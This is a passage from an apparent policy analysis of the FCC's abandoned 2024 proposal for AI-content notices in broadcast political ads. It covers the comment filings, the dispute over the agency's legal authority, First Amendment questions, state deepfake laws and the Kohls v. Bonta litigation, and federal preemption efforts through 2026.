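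The broadcasters argued that it makes no difference to the candidate's message whether the children in the playground ad are real, and under the Center's test, the ad could run without a notice. An AI-made background is not always so harmless. In 2023 the Republican National Committee released an ad with realistic AI scenes of boarded-up shops, military patrols and waves of immigrants to show what it thought would happen if President Biden won again. The Center also cited this ad as a cause for concern. But a viewer who understood it as a prediction would not be misled about past events, so it might not need a notice under the Center's test either.

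The Pelosi video shows the clearest advantage of the Center's version. Slowing the footage misleads viewers about what happened just as much as altering it with AI would.

### Who would judge the reasonable viewer

The drawback of the Center's test is that someone has to apply it, and the Center did not say who. An advertiser would have to predict how a reasonable person would understand its ad, whereas the FCC's draft only asked it to say how the ad was made. The advertiser would therefore be the first to apply the test, and it would have the most reason to say that the ad did not meet it, because saying that it did would come close to admitting that the ad was deceptive.

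Advertisers had reason to lie to stations even under the original draft. The State Broadcasters Associations (2024) argued that an advertiser willing to deceive the public would also deceive the station, especially since only the station would face legal risk. The Center's policy on truthful answers would have given stations a written rule to apply to advertisers, but the Center did not propose a penalty for breaking it. A station could refuse an ad from a dishonest super PAC but could not easily refuse one from a candidate, because federal law bars stations from censoring candidates' ads.

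In California and New York, a candidate depicted in deceptive media can sue the distributor, and must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence. The Center did not suggest a similar process for the FCC. If a candidate complained about an opponent's ad, the station might have had to decide within days whether the ad was misleading, with the FCC reviewing that decision later.

This makes it harder to accept the Center's view that the burden on stations would be "negligible." The Center reasoned that stations already air disclaimers and keep political files, so they would only have to add a question and a policy. The State Broadcasters Associations disputed this, saying that many stations have five or fewer employees and that a notice of four seconds or more does not fit into a commercial break without cutting into a program or another ad. Justin Nielson, an analyst quoted by S&P Global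 Market Intelligence (2024), was less worried, because most local ads are not AI-generated. The Center's test would probably have reduced the number of notices, but it would also have given stations and advertisers more to argue about in each case.

### What Public Citizen and EPIC wanted instead

Public Citizen also wanted fewer notices, but its test depended more on how much of the content was artificial. The test would have covered material that computational technology had "completely or primarily generated or significantly edited," including realistic scenes in which people say or do things they never said or did. It drew on the policies of social media companies, which had already faced the problem of labeling too much. Meta, for example, had changed its labels after users complained that lightly retouched images were marked as made with AI.

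An advertiser could answer Public Citizen's question more easily than the Center's, because it would not have to guess what viewers would think. But more harmless ads would need a notice, probably including the playground ad if AI had made all of the footage. Public Citizen also gave stations clearer instructions for handling complaints. A station would have to add a notice if it received compelling evidence, such as a statement from the person depicted that the events never happened. If the evidence was weaker, the station would have to question the advertiser. The National Association of Broadcasters opposed any duty to investigate such claims. It said that detection tools were unreliable and that candidates could make false accusations to get an opponent's ad off the air.

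EPIC focused on the content of the notice. Fergusson pointed out that the FCC's wording would be the same for an AI-made jingle and a deepfake of an opponent. He wanted stations to ask how an ad used AI and then say so on air, for example by announcing that AI had generated the depiction of a candidate. He also wanted their political files to list any watermarks, which are visible or hidden marks that identify AI content, although he acknowledged that researchers had found ways to break watermarks. He went further than the Center by asking the FCC to reconsider restricting stations that knowingly air deceptive AI content, much as it already restricts harmful hoaxes.

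A more specific notice would have worked well for the Never Back Down ad. Viewers could have learned that AI had produced Trump's voice, and nobody would have had to decide whether putting his real words in a fake voice was substantially misleading. But EPIC's approach would not have helped with the Pelosi video, because its proposed notices, like the FCC's, were only about AI.

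## Whether the FCC could require the notice, and what became of the proposal

The FCC needed authority from a statute to require any such notice. Its two Republican commissioners thought no statute gave it that authority, and they voted against the proposal in July 2024. One of them, Brendan Carr, became chairman in January 2025.

### The dispute over authority

Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, argued that Congress had given the FCC only a few specific jobs in political advertising: making sure that stations offer rival candidates equal access, keep records of political ads and name the sponsors. The FCC had also cited its general power to make rules for broadcasting, but Carr thought that by spelling out narrow duties, Congress had ruled out using that power to add more. He did not expect the courts to side with the FCC, because the Supreme Court had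 just decided in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of its own statute.

Opponents also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. The Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, called AI in political ads a "paradigmatic case" in its *FSF Files Comments on FCC's Propose Rules for AI Generated Content* (2024). The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argued that bills Congress had declined to pass would have been unnecessary if the FCC already had the power. That evidence is weak because one of the group's examples, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would have banned deceptive content, not authorized on-air notices.

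Carr also thought the FEC should regulate the matter. He quoted *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*, a 1988 decision in which a federal appeals court called the FEC the "exclusive administrative arbiter" of questions about names and disclaimers. The Center for American Progress (2024), a liberal think tank that supported the proposal, replied that Carr had left out the court's next sentence, which said the Postal Service could still act against other false statements in a political fundraising letter, such as a false claim about how much the group had raised. The think tank added that the FEC's disclaimer rules do not cover many political ads. For example, when a nonprofit group runs an ad about a ballot measure or a candidate for governor, the FCC's rules on naming sponsors apply, but the FEC's disclaimer rules do not.

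The Brennan Center similarly wrote that the FCC had a long history of adding its own safeguards for ads that the FEC also regulates, and that the FEC's interpretive rule did not cover the vast majority of the ads in the FCC's plan. The Free State Foundation, by contrast, argued that if the agency in charge of campaign ads could not regulate AI in them, the FCC certainly could not. Neither inference is very strong, because the two agencies work under different statutes. Congress could have given the FCC a power that it withheld from the FEC, but a gap in the FEC's rules does not give the FCC authority to fill it.

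The supporters had a good answer to the claim that the FEC has exclusive authority in this area, but they said less about the source of the FCC's authority. The sponsorship law requires stations to disclose who paid for an ad, not how the buyer made it. The Center agreed with other commenters that the plan was within the FCC's jurisdiction, but did not develop the argument itself. Without deference from the courts, the FCC would have had difficulty defending the plan.

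### Why courts treat disclosure more gently than a ban

A notice requirement adds a sentence to an ad but leaves it on the air, while a ban on deepfakes removes the ad. For this reason the Supreme Court applies a milder test, exacting scrutiny, to election disclosure. The government must show that the disclosure is substantially related to an important interest. Since a 2021 decision it must also show that the requirement is narrowly tailored, but it does not have to use the least restrictive method, which strict scrutiny would require.

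The Brennan Center relied on two of the Supreme Court's campaign finance cases. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Court upheld disclosure rules for broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election, reasoning that disclosure does not "prevent anyone from speaking." In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld the requirement that ads identify their sponsors. The Center argued that the government's interest in an informed electorate applied equally to AI content.

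Americans for Prosperity answered that these cases were about who is speaking and who is paying. It argued that the Court has accepted only two reasons for such disclosure, preventing corruption and telling voters who is trying to influence their lawmakers, and that how an ad was made has little to do with either. The group also objected that the use of AI is a subject of political debate, so a compulsory notice would force advertisers to treat it as important even if they don't think it is.

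The group was right that the precedents do not directly cover the FCC's notice. A sponsor's name is also a plain fact that few viewers would hold against an ad, but the AAPC, the consultants' trade group, feared that an AI notice would end up "poisoning the well." It imagined a campaign that had to air the notice because it used AI to touch up its candidate's hair color, while an attack ad that deceived viewers with stock photos needed none. The AAPC also calculated that the notice and the sponsor's statement already required of candidates would together take up nearly eight seconds of a thirty-second ad.

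The Center's narrower definition would have dealt with the hair color problem and makes the rule look better tailored. But "substantially manipulated" is a more damaging label, and someone would still have to judge what is misleading. Carr gave an example of how unreliable such judgments could be. In June 2024 the *New York Times* described videos of President Biden looking frail as misleading "cheap fakes." A few weeks later, after Biden's debate with Trump, the paper treated one of them as evidence of his decline, according to Carr. The FCC's draft probably did not cover these videos, since nobody claimed that they involved AI. The Center's version covered cheapfakes, so it was more exposed to this objection than the FCC's draft.

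Cooksey's position helps the Center a little. His argument against an FEC ban depends on the Center's starting premise that disclosure is less restrictive than a ban, and he named disclosure as a course the government could take instead. He never said that a compulsory AI notice would be constitutional, though. Americans for Prosperity quoted him at length against the FCC's plan, which he did oppose, but mainly because he thought it would intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction.

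### Stations, online ads and state labels

Stations complained about the work the notice would involve, as they had about the airtime it would take. The Center for American Progress replied that stations already make political advertisers fill in a standard form before buying time, and could add a question to it. ABC, NBCUniversal and TelevisaUnivision already required advertisers to disclose dramatized or reenacted events. If someone complained that an ad contained undisclosed AI content, the station could ask the sponsor for evidence and let its own lawyers decide, as it does when someone calls an ad defamatory.

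That procedure works for ads from outside groups but not for candidates' own ads, which stations may not censor. Carr asked how the FCC could hold a station liable for airing an ad without the notice when the law required the station to run the ad. He also cited a 2022 appeals court ruling that the FCC could not make stations independently investigate who their sponsors were. The draft mostly avoided this problem by letting stations rely on the buyer's answer and add the notice themselves. The problem remained when a candidate gave a false answer and a rival complained.

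The notice would also have appeared on television but not online. Carr warned that viewers who got used to seeing it on television might take its absence online as a sign that an ad was real. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that broadcasters and the film industry thought advertisers might move to platforms without a notice.

The Center for American Progress said Carr had it backwards. Google had required labels on election ads with synthetic content since November 2023, and Meta had required them on realistic fakes in political ads since January 2024. An ad that needed a label on those platforms could run on television without one. This is a good reply but a limited one, because Google and Meta together accounted for only about a tenth of political ad spending. The reply also doesn't apply to streaming services, or to a video that a campaign posts rather than runs as an ad. The platforms'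 rules are also voluntary, though the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) found that most social media platforms still had them in June 2026.

The remaining practical objection was that states had their own label laws. Pillsbury pointed out that most of these laws applied only to deceptive AI content, whereas the FCC's draft applied to any AI content, so one ad might need two differently worded notices. The Brennan Center thought the variety of state laws was a reason for a federal rule. It noted that Michigan and New Hampshire, among others, had exempted broadcast stations that are paid to air such ads, which it took as recognition that stations were the FCC's responsibility. The exemptions would have reduced the conflict for stations, but a campaign might still have had to put the state's label in its ad and have the station add the FCC's. The Center's definition,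 modeled on state laws, would at least have made the state and federal rules apply to roughly the same ads.

The National Association of Broadcasters asked the FCC to close the proceeding without action. It said that only Congress could regulate the people who make the ads and cover every platform, according to TV Tech's *NAB Tells FCC Its Plan for Political AI Disclosure Can't Stand*. The Center did not think the FCC should wait for Congress.

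### The proposal after Carr took over

According to Carr's dissent, the FCC had meant to finish the rule before Election Day in 2024. It did not, and two months after the election Carr, who had called the plan "as misguided as it is unlawful," became chairman. No rule followed, so stations never had to ask the question or air the notice. In March 2026, Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* said that the previous administration's federal efforts "did not lead to national rules," and Wiley's lawyers wrote in June that federal law still did not regulate deepfakes in political ads.

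In October 2026, the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to relax its separate rules on political robocalls, including calls with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire had used an AI-generated voice.

### State laws and the courts

In September 2024 the Center counted nineteen states and the District of Columbia with laws on deepfakes and other deceptive media in elections. The District should probably not have been on the list. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, which the Center cited, shows a District bill that failed in December 2024 and another introduced in July 2025, but no law. The number of states has since grown to 31, not counting Hawaii, where a court struck down the law, and Massachusetts, where it expired. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws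 to Regulate Election Deepfakes* named Maryland as the thirtieth, in May 2026, and Louisiana followed in June.

These laws differ a great deal. Broadcast Law Blog described a YouTube ad from March 2026 that attacked James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. In it, a convincing AI version of Talarico read out what were apparently his own old tweets and added approving remarks such as "so true." The ad closely resembles the one in which an AI Trump read his own post, except that the Talarico ad also included invented words. It had a small "AI Generated" label in one corner, but many states require a longer label. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, Minnesota bans unauthorized deepfakes of candidates, even labeled ones, if the maker intends to hurt the candidate or influence the election.

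The Center's analysis and NBC News's own review found most of the laws broad enough to face serious legal challenges, according to an August 2024 NBC story excerpted by AllSides (2024). The first important test came within weeks, over California's AB 2839, which restricted materially deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, had made a video in which a fake Kamala Harris called herself the "ultimate diversity hire." The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that the governor cited the video when he signed the law. Kohls sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked the law. He held in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that California had not used the least restrictive means of protecting its elections.

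Mendez permanently struck down the law in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reported that he accepted election integrity as a compelling interest, but found that the law censored speech and also compelled it, by letting satirists post deepfakes only if they labeled them as such. He also found the law too vague. According to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by the legal group that represents Kohls, California could not say whether his video broke the law. The state appealed, and both sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026.

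Earlier that August, Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, which would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Kohls's lawyers say Mendez based that ruling on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

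The Center had recommended a different law to the FCC as a model, an older California statute that exempts satire without requiring a label. The rulings also concerned people and platforms facing lawsuits or removal orders, a heavier burden than a four-second notice on a paid ad. But they weaken the assumption that a label is always the safe choice. A judge who thinks a label ruins a joke will treat the label as a burden on satire, and the Center had not asked the FCC to exempt satire explicitly.

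### The attempt to override state laws

As states added laws, the federal government began looking for ways to override them. In September 2025 Carr said the FCC was exploring whether it could block "heavy handed" state rules on AI, though experts doubted it had the authority, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). The agency then raised the idea in an inquiry about barriers to building telecom networks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, a group of state attorneys general replied that the law in question had never covered "state oversight of decisions made by software."

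On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The next day, Carr said the agency would start considering one (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). He was more guarded when asked about the order. "We're open-minded on where that goes," he said, according to FedScoop.

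This plan is in some tension with his dissent. In 2024 Carr said the FCC could not require AI notices from stations that it licenses, and a year later he was considering disclosure by AI developers, which it does not license. But much of his dissent was about political speech and the FEC, and opening a proceeding did not commit him to finding that the FCC had the power. A standard for AI models also would not serve the same purpose as the 2024 proposal. The public might learn how a company tests its system without viewers learning that the candidate on the screen is fake.

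The FCC's 90-day deadline would begin only when the Commerce Department published a list of burdensome state laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The list was to include laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, so it could have included some laws requiring labels on deepfakes. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce missed its deadline of March 11, 2026, and had still not published the list in late April. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the year's main attempts to override state laws as the executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, but did not include an FCC standard.

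Congress could override state laws much more securely than an agency could. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers. It would not affect state rules for people who use AI. Most deepfake laws are rules of this kind, so they would probably survive. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, wants to go further and keep any state law that is stronger than the federal one. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said at a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, that states should keep regulating deepfakes while the federal government handles catastrophic risks.

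Public Citizen has asked Congress not to override state law. The Brennan Center for Justice told the FCC in 2024 that "piecemeal state regulation is no substitute for consistent federal rules," but it was arguing for a federal notice, not for removing state protections without replacing them. In a later report on the lessons of the 2024 elections, the Center addressed its recommendations on AI to policymakers "at all levels," which includes the states.
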